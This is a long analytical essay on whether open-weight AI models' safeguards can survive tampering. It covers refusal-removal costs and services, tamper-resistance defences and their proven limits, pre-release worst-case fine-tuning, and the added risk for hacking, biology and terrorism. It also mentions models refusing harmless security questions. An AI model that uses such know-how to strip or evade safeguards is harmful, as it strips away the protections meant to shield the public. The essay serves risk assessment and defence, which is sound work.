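A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A common type of accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes at four bits (half a byte) each, so K3 needs at least 18 of these accelerators. At the same precision, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 4 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 35, so either fits on a single accelerator. The largest Llama 3 model needs about 203 gigabytes, or three accelerators.

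According to Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 (2026), the company publishes the model in MXFP4, a four-bit number format, and trained it to work with that format from the first stage of fine-tuning onward. Owners of other models often save memory by compressing the weights to four bits, but K3's weights are already four-bit, so that saving isn't available. A user made this point on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models, to somebody who hoped to run K3 in 640 gigabytes.

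The actual download is somewhat larger than calculated, at 1.54 terabytes according to the same discussion and about 1.56 according to Forkast, probably because the format stores scaling factors alongside the weights and some parts of the model use more precise numbers. At that size, the model needs at least 20 accelerators. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot's model card. This reduces arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters, so all of them must be kept in memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators because the model runs more efficiently on a large group of closely linked chips.

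A business can afford to rent the accelerators. The prices in *Badllama 3* imply that one cost at most about $3.30 an hour in 2024, so 20 would cost about $67 an hour and 64 about $213. These estimates are rough, because newer chips and closely linked clusters can cost more, and a provider may require a longer lease.

Altering K3 is a separate task from running it, and it was unclear whether anyone outside Moonshot could retrain such a large model in four-bit form. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running large models, retrained it for a harmless purpose when the weights came out in July. Twelve hours of further training raised K3's score on a mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. On 64 accelerators at the 2024 price, such a run would cost about $2,600. Forty runs, the number Hossain and colleagues allowed for each attack, would cost about $100,000, though runs that only remove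 refusals have usually been much shorter.

Forkast expects that users will be able to remove K3's safeguards with little fine-tuning, but it infers this from research on other models. Hackers don't need to remove them, since K3 helped with attacks without refusing in the official tests. Based on the available figures, removing the safeguards in other fields would probably cost thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands, and require engineers who can keep a cluster running. That rules out most lone amateurs, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could do it.

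### Why one removal serves many users

Only one person has to overcome that barrier, because the result can be shared. The fine-tuning in *Badllama 3* produced an add-on file of under 100 megabytes that anyone could attach to their own copy of the model to switch off its refusals immediately. People also publish complete models with the safeguards already removed. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by refusal ablation, compared with about 600 in 2024. That figure counts listings, not distinct or capable models, and many of the models are probably small. Still, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails in the models of this kind that it tested.

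Copies of models with their safeguards removed also reach people who weren't looking for them. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, argued in *Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google’s Open AI Models* that modified and redistributed models are a supply-chain problem, and that businesses need to know where a model came from and who has changed it.

Someone who downloads an altered model still needs a computer that can run it, but hosted access removes that need. By September 2026, a start-up in Palo Alto was selling access to a version without refusal behavior of GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The start-up does not offer the altered weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Customers send requests to the start-up's machines and need neither accelerators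 nor knowledge of how to alter a model.

The start-up claims that the removal left the model's reasoning and coding unchanged. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) reports that, in the start-up's own tests, the stripped model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, and solved 105 tasks on another in two hours. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 did better on some of the tests. To verify the claim, an independent tester would have to run the same benchmarks on GLM-5.3 before and after the removal. The claim is still plausible, given how little refusal ablation damaged the Llama models.

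The company's models still will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, a spokesperson told Gizmodo (*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). The company also sells its product as a tool for defence. Security teams have to reproduce attacks, and ordinary models often refuse to help them. One of the founders said the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report. The complaint about refusals has some basis, since many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 found that it refused harmless questions on security and biology. Some security firms told TechCrunch that they value models with their safeguards removed for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

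Critics reply that attackers can buy the same access. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared such models to sociopaths and predicted that people would use them for harm. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen said a "grey market" in altered models was coming, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without regulation.

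The developer of one free removal tool defends open availability on different grounds. He told NPR that a handful of companies should not decide what everyone may ask, and that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, their power would become permanent. His argument supports giving everyone such models, including attackers. The start-up's argument is narrower because it depends on the customers being defenders, and SC Media reports that the company had not yet put robust identity checks in place. Unlike someone who publishes a file, the company could still add these checks and cut off customers who turned out to be attackers. The needs of defenders justify selling only to customers the company can identify as defenders.

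## Can safeguards be built to survive changes to the weights?

The developer of an open-weight model cannot check who downloads it, so any protection that lasts after download must be built into the weights before release. The goal is tamper resistance, which means making the safeguards hard to remove even for someone who has the weights. The model must also stay useful, since most people who download one want to run or adapt it for ordinary work.

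Researchers often measure how hard a safeguard is to remove by the number of fine-tuning steps it takes. In each step, the training program runs the model on a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo the protective methods known in 2025 within several hundred steps.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

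O'Brien and colleagues suspected that those methods failed because they were applied after the knowledge was in the weights. If a model never acquires the knowledge, an attacker has to supply it.

To test this, the team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had filtered biology relevant to weapons. The filter first flagged documents using a list of technical terms, and about 92% contained too few of the terms to be flagged. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. In the stricter version, the team dropped every flagged document. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training.

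The team then tested the models on the same kind of harmless multiple-choice exam that Dombrowski and colleagues used. A model can score 46% on this exam just by always choosing the longest answer, almost twice what it would get by guessing at random. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version that presents each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

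In the main attack, the team trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing protections. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing biology knowledge, but it quickly defeated the main rival method, circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal calculations are disrupted on dangerous subjects.

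The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two processors. At the 2024 rental price worked out earlier, that comes to roughly $110, though these chips were newer and probably more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues concede that somebody who can run 100 steps can run thousands more, and they expect the main obstacle to be getting the text to train on. The exams and text collections they drew on had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. It is not yet known how good that material would have to be.

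Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, got a less reassuring result from the strictly filtered model. At the fastest training setting they tried, its score on the biology exam rose from 41% to 62% in about 126 steps. At a slower setting, it had reached only 48% after 510 steps. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama passed 60% in ten steps at the fast setting, so filtering probably slowed the attack. The two teams' set-ups differ, and some of the rise may reflect skill at multiple-choice exams rather than new biology knowledge. Still, the figure of 10,000 steps covers only the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and they think more effective ones are likely to exist.

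Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. The researchers answer that a model adds little in that case, because the attacker could have run the search and read the paper without it. That seems right for a single fact but is less convincing for a long project, where the attacker may need help combining many papers and working out why an experiment failed.

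Circuit breaking helped here because it kept the model from using the summary properly, and models with both protections resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one. But none of the defences held when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model and then gave it the text. They also tried teaching models false biology, using papers that another AI model had rewritten with errors. This brought no clear benefit, and the models often scored higher on the exam.

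Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, but no particular facts to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. If so, filtering can keep specialist knowledge out of a model, but some other part of training has to make the model refuse harmful requests. Hacking is probably a difficult case for filtering because much of the skill involved is ordinary programming.

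These results come from small models without chat training that were weaker than other models of their size. The evidence from a larger model is mixed. Before training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it published in August 2025, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The remaining data still left plenty to learn from, so the result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. But it does mean that filtering the training data provides little assurance until the developer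 has measured what the model still knows.

### Making the weights hard to retrain

Another approach leaves the knowledge in place and tries to make further training slow or impossible. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the examples. One can picture the loss as a landscape in which training looks for low ground. Where the ground curves sharply, a long step overshoots, so the trainer has to take short ones and needs more of them. For a simple bowl-shaped landscape, the best standard method is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after about

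k = √(2LD²/ε) − 1

steps, where L measures the sharpest curvature and D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Making L four times as large roughly doubles the number of steps. If L is large enough, any step short enough to be stable is also too small for the computer's arithmetic to register, and training achieves nothing.

Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. It multiplies selected quantities in a few of the model's layers by a large factor and adds layers that cancel the effect on the answers. The developer applies it once, before release. Treated models' scores on standard benchmarks changed by no more than about a point. The team applied SpecDef, with a factor of 10,000, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama whose biology knowledge had been suppressed by an earlier method. When they fine-tuned the treated model to recover that knowledge,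 it broke down within about ten steps at nearly every setting.

All ten earlier defences they tested, including *Deep Ignorance*, failed once the attacker varied the step size. TAR, for instance, kept the biology score at 31% for 510 steps at the gentlest setting, but at the most aggressive setting the score passed 60% in about 66 steps. Anyone who had tested TAR only at the gentlest setting would have thought it worked. Similarly, the attacks by Hossain and colleagues got through the hardened models in their collection.

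SpecDef blocks all further training, harmful or harmless, which is a serious drawback for ordinary users. A hospital, for example, could not adapt a treated model to its X-ray images. Rosati and colleagues hope later versions will obstruct only harmful training, but they haven't built one.

They also prove that a skilled attacker can undo SpecDef and every other defence of its type. First, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, the tables of numbers that link one layer to the next, so all such defences must act on those matrices. This holds under assumptions that most modern networks roughly meet, such as inputs of limited size. Second, if the defender has raised the largest of these quantities to M, an attacker can bring it down to the k-th root of M with a model about k times as large. A value of one million, for example, shrinks to 1,000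 in a model twice the size and to 100 in one three times the size.

Even if the defender makes the factor enormous, the attacker's costs therefore grow only slowly. Rosati and colleagues measured this on a small model with 360 million parameters, which lost its refusals within ten steps when undefended. With SpecDef in every layer and a factor of 100,000, the attacker needed a model about four times as large. Raising the factor 100-fold, to ten million, increased this to about ten times as large. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can still handle. A tenfold increase would be expensive on a model the size of Kimi K3. But treating every layer also more than doubled the small model's size before any attack, and every ordinary user of a large model treated the same way would have to pay for that increase.

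The value of such a defence depends on whom it is meant to stop. Rosati and colleagues distinguish between safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, and security, where somebody is. Typically, a safety problem arises when a business fine-tunes a model on harmless data and accidentally weakens its refusals, as happened to the largest Llama 3 model in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests. An obstacle is enough to prevent this, because the business has no reason to look for a way round it. In its present form, though, SpecDef would prevent the accident by stopping the business from fine-tuning the model.

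The proof means that no method in this family can guarantee security. Rosati and colleagues expect that even a defence that forced attackers to spend heavily on training would deter only people with little skill or money, not a state developing weapons. Most users belong to the first group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. But a single skilled attacker can publish a model with its safeguards removed for everyone else to use, so deterring unskilled attackers is less useful than it seems.

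The proof covers only defences that work by slowing training down. It gives an attacker no quicker way to obtain facts that the model never learned, so it does not make data filtering any less effective. Rosati and colleagues also suggest looking at encryption and at hardware that verifies what software is running, though neither yet provides a guarantee for open-weight models.

### Stripping one's own model before release

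A developer that can't prevent the removal of safeguards can at least find out beforehand what its model could do without them. Testing the safeguarded version doesn't reveal this, as Dombrowski and colleagues' results showed. The UK AI Security Institute favours giving auditors full access to open-weight models so that they can measure the worst case after hostile fine-tuning.

OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering its score on a hard science exam. Then they tried to make it better at biology,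 using web browsing and expert material, and at hacking, using 264 practice puzzles from security competitions.

They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

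On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat o3 on one, by one point, and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It outscored human experts on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, which the released version refuses to answer. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

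Overall, the altered gpt-oss was the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, mostly by small margins. The researchers gave the other three models no extra training, so the scores probably understate those models' worst-case capability, and the true margin is probably smaller. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without the alterations and the browser.

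The hacking results barely changed. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. In 74% of its attempts, the altered model didn't use the browser. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as running out of time or giving up on a good idea too early. In simulated company networks, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field.

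METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method for OpenAI. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval of the published review, and it could recommend only what the company could do within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's own table shows eight. METR considered six of the recommendations most urgent and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of them. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. The study therefore reports the model's scores without the score that would have counted as High.

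Outsiders may do better later, because the weights stay available while training methods improve, chips get cheaper and people collect more data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that they didn't try adding back the biology texts that had been filtered out. METR adds that OpenAI's exercise left out the case where a biology company with a larger budget retrains the model for legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

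OpenAI's researchers had some grounds for thinking that they were near the ceiling. The model had already gone through extensive training before release, and none of the additional methods they tried on hacking gained more than four percentage points. This is good evidence about what attackers could do in August 2025, but much weaker evidence about what they could do in 2027. If a later test gave a different result, the developer could not withdraw the model.

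In 2026 the American company Thinking Machines published a test of this kind for its open-weight model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities, along with internal tests and tests by four outside organisations. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also asked whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use even if it didn't extend them, which benchmark scores alone don't measure. Such tests are not yet a common requirement. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI in several jurisdictions, found large differences in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model.

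OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on comparison with models that anyone could already download. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single developer having added much. Kimi K3, released about a year after gpt-oss, helped with attacks in the official tests, so a developer can now publish a far better hacking model than gpt-oss and truthfully report that it adds little to what is already available. A fixed limit on capability would not rise with each release. Concordia AI and Z.ai (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adopt fixed limits and argue that warning levels in pre-release tests should be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can still intervene after release.

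## How much danger does removing the safeguards add?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both argued that their open-weight models added little to what anyone could already download. That is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models, search engines and books already allow. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to estimate it. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method, the analyst specifies the threat, works out what risk and defences would exist without open models, and gathers evidence of the risk the weights add. The analyst then assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and Bommasani looked at cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, and found too little research to estimate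 the marginal risk. Researchers have since learned much more about what models can do than about how people use them.

### What an estimate needs

The added danger depends on how capable the model is, what its users could do without it, how many of them would use it to do harm, and how well society defends itself. Suppose that N₀ people would attempt a certain crime without the model, each with a chance p₀ of succeeding. With the model, N₁ people attempt it, each with a chance p₁. If every success does harm h, the model adds

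(N₁p₁ − N₀p₀) × h.

The model's capability affects p₁, the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model, and the users' other means determine p₀, the chance without it. Good defences lower both chances, as well as the harm from a successful attempt. In an invented example, 1,000 people would try without the model, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, so one would succeed on average. Access to a model without safeguards raises each person's chance by 40%, to 1.4 in 1,000, and leads another 200 people to try. The average rises to 1,200 × 0.0014 = 1.68 successes, an increase of 0.68. That increase would be catastrophic if a success meant a pandemic, but would hardly matter for credit-card fraud.

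Most of these numbers are unknown, and they differ from place to place. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the same model can be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another, depending, for example, on whether DNA synthesis companies screen their customers' orders. Open models can also strengthen defences, since defenders can run them too.

The estimate of added danger also depends on the baseline. Comparing the stripped model with the unaltered one shows the effect of removing the safeguards, while comparing it with the best tool the attacker already had shows the effect of the release as a whole. Dombrowski and colleagues measure the safety gap by comparing each model only with its own stripped version, so their measure leaves out search engines and rival models.

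### What Kimi K3 added for hackers

Hacking is the easiest danger to test directly, because a model can carry out the whole attack itself on a simulated network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the British and American institutes' tests of Moonshot's model in July, shortly before its weights were released. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two strongest closed models.

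The gap between 17 and 28.5 steps is a difference in capability, because the institutes tested the American models with safeguards off. The public gets those models with safeguards on, so the gap doesn't reflect the options an attacker had. An attacker without vetted access could already download GLM-5.2, the best open-weight hacking model as of June. It reached step 11 on average and scored 24% on the institutes' test of exploit development, against 32% for K3. K3's release added about six steps and eight percentage points to what was freely available, plus the first known completion of this attack by an open-weight model. Since K3 already helped with attacks without refusing, removing its safeguards would add next to nothing to the danger from hacking.

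The numbers are imprecise. The steps take unequal amounts of work, as TechInformed points out, and the later ones need longer chains of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 has done less than half the work. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes could run only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

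The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders, it contained a deliberate route to the goal, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. But the testers stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while a real attacker could continue or start again. A success rate of one in ten might be enough against a badly monitored company.

### How long closed models' safeguards protect anyone

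A closed model's safeguards keep a hacking ability from the public only until an open-weight model has the same ability. The UK's AISI measured this delay in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, before K3's weights were available. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate hacking tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated networks.

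On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On the 32-step network attack, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. These figures apply only to hacking. For capabilities in general, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag at less than a year and shrinking.

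If a lag of four to seven months is typical, much of what Anthropic's safeguards kept from hackers in February was available by June to anyone who could run the open model GLM-5.2. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Lower prices can increase the number of attackers even when the newer model is no more capable than the older one.

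The protection could end sooner than the lag suggests, because an attacker may find a jailbreak or steal the weights. It could also last longer. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model would match them between August and November. AISI says its results do not predict this, and K3 was still well behind the best American models in July. Open-weight developers can also lengthen the delay. Z.ai first let vetted security firms examine GLM-5.3, then opened a hosted service, and published the weights only after its safety tests.

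AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. A software company that releases a fix within weeks gets the full benefit, but a hospital that takes a year to install it gets almost none, because attackers will probably have an equally capable open-weight model before then.

### Novices in a laboratory

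Unlike hacking, making a biological weapon requires somebody to work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models help beginners with such work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 of them to have internet access but no AI, and the other 77 to have access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

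The participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, and so did five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they got, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval is wide enough that AI could have lowered the success rate from 6.6% to under 2% or raised it to about 17%.

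The other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that someone with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

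The models ran with their safety classifiers off. Hong and colleagues do not mention removing refusal training in their description of the models, so the models were presumably still trained to refuse dangerous requests. This training probably made little difference, since the laboratory work was harmless and gave the models little reason to refuse. The trial compared using AI with not using it, so it did not measure how much danger removing the safeguards adds. Measuring that would require another group using the same models with every safeguard on, and a task dangerous enough for the safeguards to block, which would be hazardous to run.

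The trial gives some evidence about models of that generation with their safeguards removed. Removing a model's refusals cannot give a beginner more help than the model is able to give, and these models gave only modest help on work they had little reason to refuse. In the DNA assembly task, they often got the DNA sequences and materials wrong, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

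Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Today's models are better than those of summer 2025, and users with more practice might get more help from them. But the real task would be harder in one respect, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The trial is consistent with those tests, since it was too small to rule out such help either.

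### The counter-terrorism benchmark

Most terrorist attacks require neither a laboratory nor a software exploit. To test how readily models help with these more ordinary attacks, the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism put nearly 2,500 requests to 27 models in a pilot study, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). It judged that about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

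Two of the 27 were open-weight models stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Each model gave only about 90 answers, but the difference from the others is large. Since 57% of all answers were outright refusals, at most 43% complied even in part, so the stripped models complied at least twice as often as the average. A comparison with the same two models before the removal would be more useful, but the announcement doesn't give those scores. Some of the ordinary models were also easy to persuade. When the testers presented a request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

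Tech Against Terrorism used software to run equivalent web searches, collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and grade how much the models' answers added. Measuring marginal risk requires this kind of comparison, but few tests include one. On explosives and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results.

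However, one such answer among dozens is a low bar, and a plotter has more time than the search software had. Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation, concedes in Deutsche Welle's report *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that "a determined person will eventually find most information". He argues that models make the search faster, easier and more complete, and that a chatbot can coach a user where a manual cannot. The pilot partly supports the claim about speed, but it did not test the claim about coaching, because the testers asked each question once and never followed up. No one tried to carry out the instructions either, and in Hong and colleagues' laboratory even weeks of conversation with a model seldom led to success.

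Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a conservative minimum, since it asked questions only in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. That description is reasonable for the compliance figures, because a persistent user would presumably get more answers, but it is less convincing for uplift, because such a user would also find more by searching.

Ordinary chatbots already often help users plan simple attacks, which limits how much danger removing the safeguards can add. According to ASIS International, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as would-be attackers, and eight of ten leading chatbots helped them in more than half of their responses. Meta AI helped in 97% of its responses and Perplexity in all of its. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the help included campus maps and the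 address of a party's headquarters. A search engine also supplies these. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced new models. If the fixes work, a model without safeguards will help more with such requests than mainstream chatbots do, but still not much more than a search engine.

### Evidence from real plots

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of public cases in which, by its account, AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The list has over 30 cases, which involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. It is good evidence that violent people use AI, but it cannot show how many people died because of AI, since some of those deaths might have happened without it.

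The cases in other sources mostly involve well-known chatbots. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*, French investigators allege that a man used ChatGPT to research explosives for an attack in Paris. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes an 18-year-old in Vienna whose ChatGPT logs contained violent fantasies and questions about explosives, though investigators found no imminent plot. A 16-year-old in Finland wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT before stabbing classmates. Members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told researchers from Cambridge University that the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks and design explosive devices. None of these accounts mentions a model with its safeguards removed. They are evidence that existing safeguards are weak, or that many useful questions look harmless, but we can learn little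 from them about how much danger removing the safeguards adds.

Misuse of stripped models may also be harder to spot, since no company keeps records of what people ask a model on their own laptop. Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters recommending locally run models on the group's chat server because no company could report their questions to the police. One supporter praised the code such a model had written. In discussions of using AI for attacks, the researchers saw more ideas than working results, but they caution that many foiled plots never become public.

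The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that models with their safeguards removed are not in use. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Waiting is riskier with open weights, because nobody can recall the model by the time the evidence arrives.

### What holds attackers back

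Some terrorism scholars doubt that AI changes much. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, argue that it makes propaganda and research more efficient but has given terrorists few new abilities. They say terrorists usually prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The Provisional IRA, for example, timed many of its bombs with timers made to remind motorists when their parking ran out. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

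Building more ambitious weapons takes skill as well as information. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, and it has yet to show a serious ability to use them. Broekaert and Clarke note that Islamic State learned to build increasingly lethal vehicle bombs through years of trial and error, but that the bombs' quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's engineers had been killed. A chatbot that can repeat a manual cannot easily replace people who have learned from their own failures.

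Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of ability has prevented more mass-casualty attacks than a lack of motivation, and that frontier models are beginning to supply the missing expertise. The sceptics agree that ability is scarce but doubt that a language model can provide it. For laboratory work, the trial with novices supports the sceptics, at least for the models of 2025.

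A preference for simple tools does not rule out stripped models, either. A small one runs offline on a laptop, costs nothing to download and needs no account, so it has most of the qualities that the sceptics say terrorists look for. Broekaert and Clarke add that plotters usually have to split their time between planning and staying hidden, and a private chatbot could give them more time to plan. They expect AI to make the more likely kinds of attack only moderately worse, though small gains can add up across many users. That seems a fair estimate for ordinary planning, where most of the information is available anyway.

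The argument from skill is weakest for hacking, because the model does the skilled work itself. Once the testers had let K3 into the simulated network, it completed the attack without an expert's help. Glazzard and colleagues themselves consider cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals potentially a far greater danger than terrorism with AI, in likelihood and impact. They also note that criminals' use of AI had not yet significantly disrupted the business of cybercrime. But they wrote in May 2026, two months before K3, when no open-weight model was known to have completed that attack.

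## What keeps the weights of closed models from being stolen?

The best closed models are much better at hacking than Kimi K3, and their developers keep most of that ability from the public with classifiers, account monitoring and limits on access. These protections are part of the developer's service, so they don't restrict someone who steals the weights. A stolen model keeps only the safeguards in its weights, mainly refusal training, which fine-tuning can remove.

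A thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computers that can run the stolen weights, but RAND estimated that running models of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

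### Five security levels

RAND grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker it can probably withstand. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The experts judged how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. The researchers then placed most protections against a method at the lowest security level where attackers could use that method.

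| Level | Attacker | Examples | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
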